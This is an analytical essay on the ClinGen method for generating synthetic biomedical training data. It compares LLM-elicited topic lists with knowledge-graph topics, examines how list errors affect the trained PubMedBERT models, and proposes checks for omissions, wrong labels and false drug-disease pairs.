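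The developers explain the pattern by arguing that specialised names matter most when the names themselves are the labels. In the other tasks, an obscure term from the graph may confuse the model that writes the sentences. The graph also lacks some relations, particularly between chemicals and proteins. On ChemProt, a dataset about such relations, the F1 score was 61.2 with the list and 57.0 with the graph, which fits this explanation.

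The list and the graph cost about the same, so price isn't a reason to choose one over the other. For NCBI-Disease, 1,000 synthetic examples cost $1.49 with the list and $1.41 with the graph, so a full set of 5,000 costs about $7 either way. DemoGen, which has shorter prompts, cost $1.12 per 1,000.

### How much the topics add

To see what each part of the prompt contributed, the developers removed the topics and kept the writing styles on four datasets, using the base-size PubMedBERT. The task in CDR is to decide whether a chemical causes a disease, and the task in MEDIQA-RQE is to decide whether one health question entails another.

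| Dataset | No topics | Topics from the list | Topics from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOC | 70.9 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| CDR | 58.5 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| MEDIQA-RQE | 69.9 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| NCBI-Disease | 55.1 | 56.0 | 59.5 |

The list added more than five points on HOC but less than one on NCBI-Disease, where the graph added more than four. So the elicited diseases helped least on the only dataset of the four whose task is to find disease names. A one-point gain is well within the variation between runs, so the list may not have helped there at all.

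Removing the writing styles from the version with the list lowered the score on every dataset, by 1.3 points on NCBI-Disease and 5.9 on MEDIQA-RQE. A group that copies only the list from ClinGen will therefore miss much of the benefit.

Adding topics and styles to the prompt worked better than improving its wording. The developers tried three published techniques for improving the wording, each of which produces one fixed prompt for the whole dataset. Across six datasets, the best technique averaged 60.5 at base size, compared with about 64 for both versions of ClinGen.

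It also matters which model writes the synthetic data. When the developers used MedAlpaca, a 13-billion-parameter model with medical training, the score on CHEMDNER, a dataset of chemical names, fell from 54.8 to 52.2. They think MedAlpaca was worse at following instructions.

### Why the trained model misses more names

For entity recognition, the developers also report precision and recall. Recall here is the share of the names in real test sentences that PubMedBERT finds, which is different from the recall of the list itself. At base size, the results were:

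| Dataset | Precision, list | Precision, graph | Recall, list | Recall, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 62.6 | 62.6 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| BC5CDR-Disease | 63.4 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| BC5CDR-Chemical | 77.7 | 75.0 | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| CHEMDNER | 51.4 | 48.3 | 58.8 | 69.3 |

Recall was lower with the list on all four datasets. An obvious explanation is that PubMedBERT misses diseases that the list left out. PubMedBERT can recognise names that were not in its training sentences, so an omission does not guarantee a miss, but it could still make one more likely. With $N$ names to draw from and $n$ draws, the expected number of different names in the training data is

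$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

For the list, $N=300$ and $n=5{,}000$, so every name almost certainly appears, each about 17 times. If the graph had 10,000 diseases (an assumed figure), the same number of draws would give about 3,900 different names, most of them only once or twice. A model can do well in training by memorising 300 names, but with thousands it has to learn what disease names look like and where they occur in a sentence, which should help it find new ones.

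This is plausible, but the results don't prove it. On three of the four datasets, the list gave higher precision as well as lower recall. PubMedBERT may have had a higher threshold for marking a word as a disease or chemical, which would raise precision and lower recall even if it could recognize just as many names. On the two BC5CDR datasets, the gain in precision outweighed the loss in recall, so the list gave a slightly higher F1 score.

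NCBI-Disease is the clearest case because precision was equal. The graph's F1 score was higher in all three runs, by 5.7, 2.8 and 2.0 points, an average of 3.5. But with so few runs, even this result could be due to chance: if each run used the same real examples for both versions, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is −1.3 to 8.3 points.

The large gap on CHEMDNER may have a different cause. The dataset covers chemicals in general, while the elicited lists covered drugs. If the developers used the drug list here, most of the missing chemicals were not drugs, so even a complete list would have left them out.

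Mixing the two sources doesn't settle the matter either. The developers drew half the topics from the list and half from the graph, keeping the total at 5,000 examples. If missing names were the main problem, adding the graph's names to the list's should have raised recall. On NCBI-Disease, recall at base size rose to 65.4, higher than with either source alone. At large size, however, it was 59.2 with the mixture, compared with 60.2 for the list and 64.1 for the graph. The base-size recall figure may also be wrong, because the reported precision of 58.0 and recall of 65.4 give an F1 score of 61.5, not the reported 59.2.

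Drawing topics from a random 300 of the graph's diseases, rather than all of them, would show how much the number of names matters. If the elicited list still did worse than those 300, the cause would be the choice of names or their wording. *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* does not include this test.

Whatever the cause, mixing is a reasonable choice for a group that has both sources. At base size, the mixture gave the best score on 10 of the 18 datasets. In a separate test of different proportions on four datasets, equal shares gave the best average at both sizes:

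| Graph topics : list topics | Average, base | Average, large |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| 2 : 1 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| 1 : 1 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| 1 : 2 | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| List only | 64.0 | 65.6 |

The gains are small, and mixing can also lower scores. On MQP, a test of whether two medical questions mean the same thing, the mixture scored 68.3 at base size, 3.9 points below the graph alone and 5.0 below the list alone. The developers note that a group with only a few real examples has no reliable way to choose the best proportion.

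### Nobody reports how accurate the lists were

These results would be much easier to interpret if we knew how many of the 300 diseases were real, distinct and relevant. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2023) had medical students check ClinGen's synthetic sentences, but they don't report the accuracy or coverage of the lists. The introductory page of their code repository also gives no figures for the lists, and the synthetic training data is promised there "soon".

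A check of this kind doesn't have to take long. *DR.EHR* (2025) describes a search system for health records that was trained on diseases, procedures and drugs that a small Llama model had linked to passages of clinical notes. A medical student reviewed 831 of these entities and accepted 709 (85%). Most of the errors were entities unrelated to the passage. The 85% can't be used as an estimate for ClinGen's lists, because the model in *DR.EHR* was given the notes and each entity had to fit a particular passage.

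### Names from a real training set

Tang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Does Synthetic Data Generation of LLMs Help Clinical Text Mining?*, had used a similar method several months before ClinGen, but with names from the test collections' own training data. For each name, they asked ChatGPT for 30 sentences in the style of a PubMed article that contained it. They then trained several small models on the sentences. The best of these was BioBERT, which is similar to PubMedBERT:

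| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 43.1 | 63.9 | 51.5 |
| BC5CDR-Disease | 63.1 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| BC5CDR-Chemical | 68.9 | 86.4 | 76.6 |

Names from real training data should omit few important diseases or chemicals, because the same ones tend to appear in the test data. If omissions lower recall, recall should be higher with these names than with ClinGen's list. It was higher on all three datasets, by 13.3 points on NCBI-Disease, 5.8 on BC5CDR-Disease and 2.0 on BC5CDR-Chemical. BC5CDR-Disease is the most useful comparison because precision was almost the same as with the list. On the other two, precision was much lower, so the higher recall could be explained by the model tagging more text as names.

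This is the best support for the omission explanation, but it is indirect. Tang and colleagues used a different small model and tested it on only part of the test data. They may also have had more synthetic sentences, since 30 per name would exceed 5,000 with 170 or more names.

ClinGen's developers object that a group short of training data won't have a large annotated dataset to take names from. A group with such a dataset can get far better results by training on it directly. BioBERT reached an F1 score of 86.1 on NCBI-Disease when Tang and colleagues trained it on the real sentences.

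But a group can have a good source of names without having annotated sentences. For example, a hospital could take diagnoses from its billing records without using the notes. These names would reflect the patients the hospital sees, unlike those from an elicited list or a general knowledge graph.

Tang and colleagues also varied the number of names and the number of sentences per name. Increasing either improved the results up to a point, after which the gains became marginal. For relation extraction, they used whole example sentences as seeds. Without seeds, ChatGPT produced duplicates, and the model trained on its output did much worse.

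### Later methods mostly use curated sources

Nobody appears to have used a newer model to repeat ClinGen's comparison. Most later methods for generating clinical text also pick a topic before the model writes anything, but they tend to take it from a curated source.

*MedSyn* (Kumichev, Blinov and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of symptoms as the topic, as in a conditional list. Its program chooses a diagnosis, draws one to five of its symptoms from a Russian knowledge graph, and adds a real clinical note as an example of style. The researchers built the graph by having ChatGPT extract symptoms from disease descriptions in a medical database, then checking them by hand against the descriptions.

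They tested whether synthetic notes for two diagnoses, gallbladder inflammation and hypertensive heart disease, helped a small Russian model assign diagnosis codes. Across all codes, the model's first choice was right 52.7% of the time with real notes alone. This rose to 55.8% when they added synthetic notes generated from the disease name only, and to 56.8% when the prompts also included the symptoms and the real note. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was larger for how often the right code was among the model's top five choices, which was 82.8% with the name-only prompts and 86.2% with the fuller ones. The symptoms may not explain these differences, because the name-only prompts also lacked the real note.

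Kumichev and colleagues drew each disease's symptoms at random and treated them as independent, although some never occur together and others affect only certain age groups. A program could therefore describe an impossible patient even if each symptom was correct for the disease. Lehmann and Werthebach reduced this risk by making the choice of diagnosis depend on the patient's age and sex. A language model still judged their letters less realistic than human-written ones, partly because the researchers had deliberately included very unusual cases.

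Some uses need far more concepts than any elicited list contains. In *SynCABEL*, Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues (2026) generated training data for entity linking, in which a model matches each medical term in a text to its identifier. For the English version, they had Llama 3 70B write three examples for each of 153,374 UMLS concepts. The prompts included each concept's definitions and synonyms, which a bare list of names doesn't provide. These concepts were only 6.5% of the vocabulary, because the researchers left out those without definitions.

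Adding these examples to human-annotated data raised average accuracy on four tests in English, French and Spanish from 72.3% to 75.3%. With the synthetic examples, the models could also match the results of training on all the annotated data while using up to 60% less of it. Earlier researchers had generated examples only for concepts already in the annotated data, which doesn't help a model with concepts it has never seen.

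Diagnosis codes can also serve as topics. *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy* (2026) uses ICD-10 codes to keep synthetic reports consistent with their diagnoses. For fields that have no ontology, *Enhancing Domain-Specific Encoder Models with LLM-Generated Data* (2025) describes using a model to extract the concepts from scientific abstracts. This is a useful compromise between a database and an elicited list because the names come from documents that a user can check. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) instead varies the real examples in the prompt, using embeddings to choose them.

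Curated sources also have gaps. *Synthetic Mention Corpora for Disease Entity Recognition and Normalization* notes that knowledge graphs may lack synonyms and descriptions for rare diseases. It presents 128,000 disease mentions generated with a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for the purpose.

Good results from these methods can be misleading if the test text is also synthetic. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, found that almost every study it covered tested its models on synthetic text set aside from the same source. If a list leaves out a disease, such a test probably leaves it out too, so the omission doesn't affect the score. ClinGen's developers and Tang and colleagues both tested on real text, so their results are more informative, even though they used old models.

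Synthetic text also seems to work better alongside real text than in place of it. Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025) concluded this in *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* after reviewing 94 studies. Lehmann and Werthebach found the same when they trained a small German model to find personal details. On letters written by people, its F1 score was 0.884 with synthetic training data alone, 0.956 with human-written letters alone, and 0.963 with both. ClinGen's tests used only five real examples per class in the prompt, so they don't show whether topics from an elicited list would still help a group that has thousands of annotated sentences.

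## How errors in the list reach the data and the trained model

ClinGen's prompts give the model no option for rejecting a name, so every wrong entry in the list becomes part of an instruction.

| Error in the list | Instruction to the model | What enters the data |
|---|---|---|
| A disease is missing | None | The disease appears only where the model happens to mention it |
| A symptom is among the diseases | Mention the disease named "chest pain" | "Chest pain" with a disease label |
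| One disease has three names | Three times as many requests | About 50 sentences instead of 17 |
| A disease is invented | Mention a disease that does not exist | Made-up medicine with a normal-looking label |
| A drug and a disease are falsely linked | Write that the drug causes the disease | A fluent false sentence |

Suppose that 15 of the 300 entries on a disease list are really symptoms or tests, and the program draws from the list 5,000 times. Each entry comes up about 17 times on average, and usually between 9 and 25 times. The 15 wrong entries produce about 250 wrongly labelled examples, give or take 30. If each sentence has two labelled names, the wrong labels make up about 2.5% of all labels.

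How much this matters depends on where else the 15 names occur. The model will also mention chest pain in sentences about angina and heart attacks, and will usually leave it unlabelled because it has to label only diseases. If 40 sentences leave it unlabelled, "chest pain" has the disease label in 17 of its 57 occurrences, and PubMedBERT may well learn not to label it as a disease. Opsoclonus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes, probably won't appear in sentences about anything else, so nearly all its labels will be wrong.

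Some entries that look wrong are acceptable for a particular dataset. One of the real examples in ClinGen's prompt labels "muscular rigidity" as a disease, although most doctors would call it a sign or symptom. It is worth reading the target dataset's annotation rules before deleting symptoms from a list.

A disease missing from the list can still get into the data if the model mentions it alongside a listed one. In a sample output from ClinGen's developers, the program had drawn "stroke", and the model wrote a sentence about cholesterol that also mentioned heart attacks. Common diseases are more likely than rare ones to enter the data this way.

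Synonyms and invented names do less harm in entity recognition than when the trained model has to learn how common diseases are, or when people will read the text as medical information. In entity recognition, three names for hypertension show PubMedBERT three ways of writing it, and a sentence about an invented disease still shows where disease names tend to occur.

### Where the pairs come from

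If a relation extraction prompt pairs the hay fever drug loratadine with cirrhosis and gives the label for "causes", a model that follows instructions will write that loratadine causes cirrhosis.

Even linked pairs from the graph can lead to false sentences. *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* defines the query for CDR to accept any chemical and disease with a "has_relation" link. That definition doesn't distinguish drugs that cause a disease from drugs that treat it, so the program could prompt the model for a sentence in which metformin causes diabetes. The paper's formula also draws the label independently of the topic. If the code does the same, a chemical that blocks a protein could get the label for activating it.

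Neither the *Knowledge-Infused Prompting* paper nor the front page of its code repository explains how the developers paired names from the elicited lists. They may have drawn one name at random from each list, asked the model for linked pairs, or supplied one name and let the model choose the other. The method greatly affects how many of the sentences are true. If each of 300 drugs causes 6 of the 300 diseases, random drawing would make 98% of the sentences labelled "causes" false.

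Whatever the method was, it did no visible harm on CDR. At base size, the list gave a precision of 60.6 and a recall of 66.4, compared with 57.0 and 67.4 for the graph. This is probably because relation extraction is a reading task. "Loratadine causes cirrhosis" is false, but it is a correct example of a sentence that states a causal link. Random pairs might even help, because PubMedBERT couldn't succeed by remembering which drug goes with which disease. Two lists of 300 names allow 90,000 pairs, so 5,000 random draws would produce about 4,860 different ones.

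False pairs are much worse when the trained model has to learn the medical fact itself. Suppose a program writes synthetic notes to train a diagnostic model. Each note about a disease includes three of its ten listed symptoms, drawn at random, and one of the ten, deafness, is false. Deafness will then appear in 30% of the notes about that disease. If it appears in 2% of the other notes, the model learns that deafness is 15 times as common with the disease as without it. This could easily change a deaf patient's diagnosis, as in the LIRICAL test.

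Pairs of drugs and side effects can also come from real reports. *Generation of Bilingual Synthetic Clinical Notes for Realistic Data Augmentation* describes a method that bases each synthetic note on a case report from FAERS, the FDA's database of suspected side effects. Each report means that someone suspected a drug of causing a reaction in a patient, but doesn't prove that it did.

### What the medical students checked

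ClinGen's developers had medical students read 100 random examples per class from six of the tasks. The students read at least 1,700 examples, judging by the class counts in *Knowledge-Infused Prompting*, and found no misinformation or invented content. By the rule of three, finding no errors in the 100 CDR examples would put the error rate for that task below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

This result is hard to take literally. One of the six tasks was PUBHEALTH, a fact-checking dataset in which one of the four classes is for claims that the evidence refutes. In a correctly labeled example of that class, the claim and the evidence can't both be true, so about 100 of the examples should have contained a false statement. The students presumably ignored deliberate contradictions, or judged whether the text was plausible overall. The paper doesn't report their instructions, how many students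 read each example, or whether the text came from the list or the graph.

The result gives a little evidence about the unexplained pairs. If the developers had paired drugs and diseases at random, students who checked each causal claim in the list version would have found many false ones. So either the pairs weren't random, the students saw only text from the graph version, or they judged the claims loosely.

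A review of this kind checks whether individual sentences are true, but most of the errors in an elicited list don't make any sentence false. "Many patients report chest pain" is true, so a reviewer who checks only the facts will accept it even if "chest pain" is labeled as a disease. A reviewer also can't tell from individual sentences that malaria is missing or that hypertension appears three times as often as it should. The developers conclude that their data "does not suffer from the issue of misinformation", but even if that is right, it isn't evidence that the lists were accurate or complete.

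### Plausible cases in the wrong proportions

Case-by-case review can badly miss errors in proportions, as a recent test with simulated psychiatric patients shows. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, fill in a standard eight-question depression questionnaire. In each prompt, Keough described a person's race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and told the model to follow real population statistics. The models gave 28,800 responses across all the combinations.

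The individual cases were mostly coherent. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the cases with elevated scores had at least one of the two. But 18.2% of the simulated people scored high enough for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. Some of this difference may come from the make-up of the simulated group, half of whom were transgender. However, every group that Keough could match to national survey data also scored too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a 24-point scale. Compared with a newer survey, every group still scored too high, but by about a point less. The real differences between Black and white Americans, and between Hispanic and white Americans, shrank in two of the models and flattened or reversed in the other two.

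The models in this test were told to be realistic about frequency, whereas ClinGen's program draws every listed disease with equal probability. *Hurtful Words* (2020) reports that, in one set of hospital records, the prevalence of hardening of the coronary arteries and other heart disease was 32.7%, and that of a miscellaneous group of upper respiratory diseases was 3.7%. If a list has one name for each group, each name gets about 17 sentences, although the first group is nearly nine times as common.

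Equal shares are reasonable for entity recognition, because the trained model has to find rare names too. They are a problem for a model that chooses between diagnoses. If the synthetic notes about each disease are realistic and only the proportions are wrong, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

$$P_{\text{real}}(d\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{syn}}(d\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{real}}(d)}{P_{\text{syn}}(d)}$$

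Here $x$ is the note, $d$ is the disease, and "syn" marks the synthetic data. Suppose a vague note fits both groups of disease equally well, and the patient has a disease from one of them. A model trained on equal shares of the two groups gives each a probability of 50%, but at the hospital's frequencies the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing diseases in proportion to counts from billing records or public health statistics. Given Keough's results, asking a language model for the frequencies seems risky.

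One frequency per disease isn't enough if the notes also mention the patient's age, sex or race. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) reports that diagnosis code frequencies in real records varied across combinations of gender and race, and that patients from minority groups tended to be younger. In the hospital records above, 38% of one sex and 26% of the other had heart disease. The table lists the higher figure under women, but its headings are probably swapped, because coronary disease is usually more common in men.

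A list of disease names contains no information about patients. Unless the prompt specifies the patient, the model fills in those details, and what it has learned about who gets a disease comes from unrepresentative text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) searched a public training collection of 1.2 trillion tokens for references to race and gender within 100 words of a disease name. Compared with real case rates, references to Hispanic people were too rare for nearly all the diseases, especially tuberculosis. GPT-4's estimate for tuberculosis was higher than the share in the text, so the model was not simply reproducing those counts. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the strongest current models may estimate disease frequency better than GPT-4 or the inexpensive models that Keough tested.

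### Errors that a perfect list would not prevent

The model that writes the text also makes its own mistakes. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) studied these in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* by having three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrite about 4.6 million real hospital notes in clearer language. This should be easier than writing from a disease name, because the prompt contains all the facts.

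For a small sample, they used Gemini 2.5 to split the original and rewritten notes into more than 10,000 facts and compare them. Precision is the share of facts in the rewritten note that the original supports, and recall is the share of facts in the original that the rewritten note keeps.

| Model and notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole sample | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long notes rewritten whole | 0.90 | 0.31 |
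| Llama 3.1 8B, long notes rewritten in pieces | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, whole sample | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, long notes rewritten whole | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, long notes rewritten in pieces | 0.94 | 0.78 |

About one in ten of the facts in Llama's output had no support in the original, and the output left out more than two thirds of the facts in long notes. Splitting those notes into pieces of about 150 words kept far more detail, but it led to more unsupported claims because the output sometimes included guesses about information in another piece.

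The most common error was misreading the clinical context. The models also mixed up dates, mistook blood pressure readings for breathing rates, and made up names where the originals had only blanks. They tended to replace specialist vocabulary with general terms, so a disease that is on the list and in the prompt can still appear in the output as a vaguer term.

These error rates don't apply directly to ClinGen, whose model wrote single sentences rather than hospital notes. Newer and larger models may do better, although Liu and colleagues tried two other models and got similar results. The fact-checking was exploratory and used one family of models as the judge.

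Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues list cruder faults in synthetic clinical text, including misspellings, wrong pronouns and impossible phrases such as "Hepatitis C deficiency". They also note that incoherent text was still useful for training models. Researchers measured usefulness most often, so a dataset can do well on the usual test and still contain a lot of nonsense.

### How much error the trained model can tolerate

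The damage depends on how much detail the task needs. Liu and colleagues trained and tested models on the rewritten notes. These models predicted deaths in hospital, readmissions and billing groups about as well as models trained and tested on the originals. But when they assigned diagnosis codes from a set of about 8,000, the F1 score fell by 4% to 10%. Rewriting the notes in pieces recovered much of the loss. When the researchers rewrote the same notes five times over, diagnosis coding became steadily worse while the readmission predictions stayed about the same.

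Flawed text can still help when real examples are scarce. Liu and colleagues added Mistral's rewritten notes to the real training notes and tested the coding model on real notes. Its F1 score across all codes rose only from 0.564 to 0.570. For the 391 codes that occurred just ten times in the data, it rose from 0.036 to 0.104, nearly three times as high but still poor.

GAD, one of ClinGen's datasets, suggests how much harm wrong labels do. It covers links between genes and diseases, and the labels on its real training sentences are unreliable, so the developers relabelled 350 test sentences by hand. With the elicited list, ClinGen's F1 score on GAD was 85.6 at base size and 90.4 at large size, compared with 83.8 and 86.8 for training on all 4,750 real examples. GAD was the only dataset where the list version beat the full real training data. The bad labels are probably the reason, but the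 paper doesn't report how many there were.

Random mistakes are fairly easy to tolerate. Suppose that a word in a certain context is a disease name with probability $p$, and that a share $e$ of the labels are flipped at random. The share of "disease" labels in the training data is then

$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.1, $\tilde p$ is 0.74, so "disease" is still the more common label. The same holds for any error rate below 50%. Random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed. When $p$ is near one half, the number of examples needed is multiplied by about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.1 for an error rate of 2.5% and 2.8 for 20%.

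A wrong entry in an elicited list produces the same wrong label every time it is used, so the errors aren't random. In the invented example, the overall error rate is 2.5%, but for "opsoclonus" it is close to 100%. Generating another 5,000 examples from the same list would only strengthen PubMedBERT's tendency to label opsoclonus as a disease. Nobody seems to have planted known errors in an elicited list and measured the effect on the trained model, so there is no reliable figure for how many wrong entries are too many.

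### Checks that reveal each error

The wrong labels are much easier to find in the list than in the data. A random sample of 100 synthetic sentences would include about five from the 15 wrong entries, and a reader could easily overlook them. Reading all 300 names takes less time and can expose all 15. If the model is already trained, the user can run it on real text, collect the words it wrongly marks as diseases, and look for them on the list. Any match is a strong sign that the list caused the mistake.

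The user can find omissions by calculating the list's recall by mention on a few hundred real sentences from the setting where the model will be used. Counting the mentions of each disease also shows whether a common one appears far too often or far too rarely in the synthetic data.

Low coverage matters only if the trained model actually misses the unlisted names. With $c$ for the share of mentions that are on the list, the model's recall on real text is

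$$R=c\,R_{\text{listed}}+(1-c)\,R_{\text{unlisted}}$$

Suppose the list covers 60% of mentions, and the model finds 70% of the listed names and 40% of the others, giving an overall recall of 58%. Part of the 30-point gap may arise because unlisted names also tend to be rarer and harder to recognise. A second model, trained on data generated without any topics, can be used to estimate that part. If it finds 62% of the same listed names and 38% of the unlisted ones, the gap is 24 points even without the list. Using the list then raised recall by 8 points for the names it contains and by 2 points for the rest.

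The user needs to check for false pairs before generating sentences, because a sentence will read well whether or not its pair is true. The user can look up each drug and disease in a curated source, check that the type of link matches the label, and read the pairs that have no match. This may not be worth the effort for a reading task such as CDR, but it is for a model that has to learn which symptoms belong to which disease.

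The most direct test is the rerun suggested earlier, with topics from a curated list of the same length. A third version, made from the repaired elicited list, helps explain any difference. If the repaired list does better than the original, the wrong entries did harm. If the curated list does better still, the elicited list probably had a poor choice of diseases.

The NCBI-Disease results showed that three runs of each version are too few. With the same spread, ten runs of each would reduce the uncertainty in the average difference there from nearly ±5 points to about ±1.4. At ClinGen's prices, writing the data for ten runs with each of two lists would cost roughly $140.
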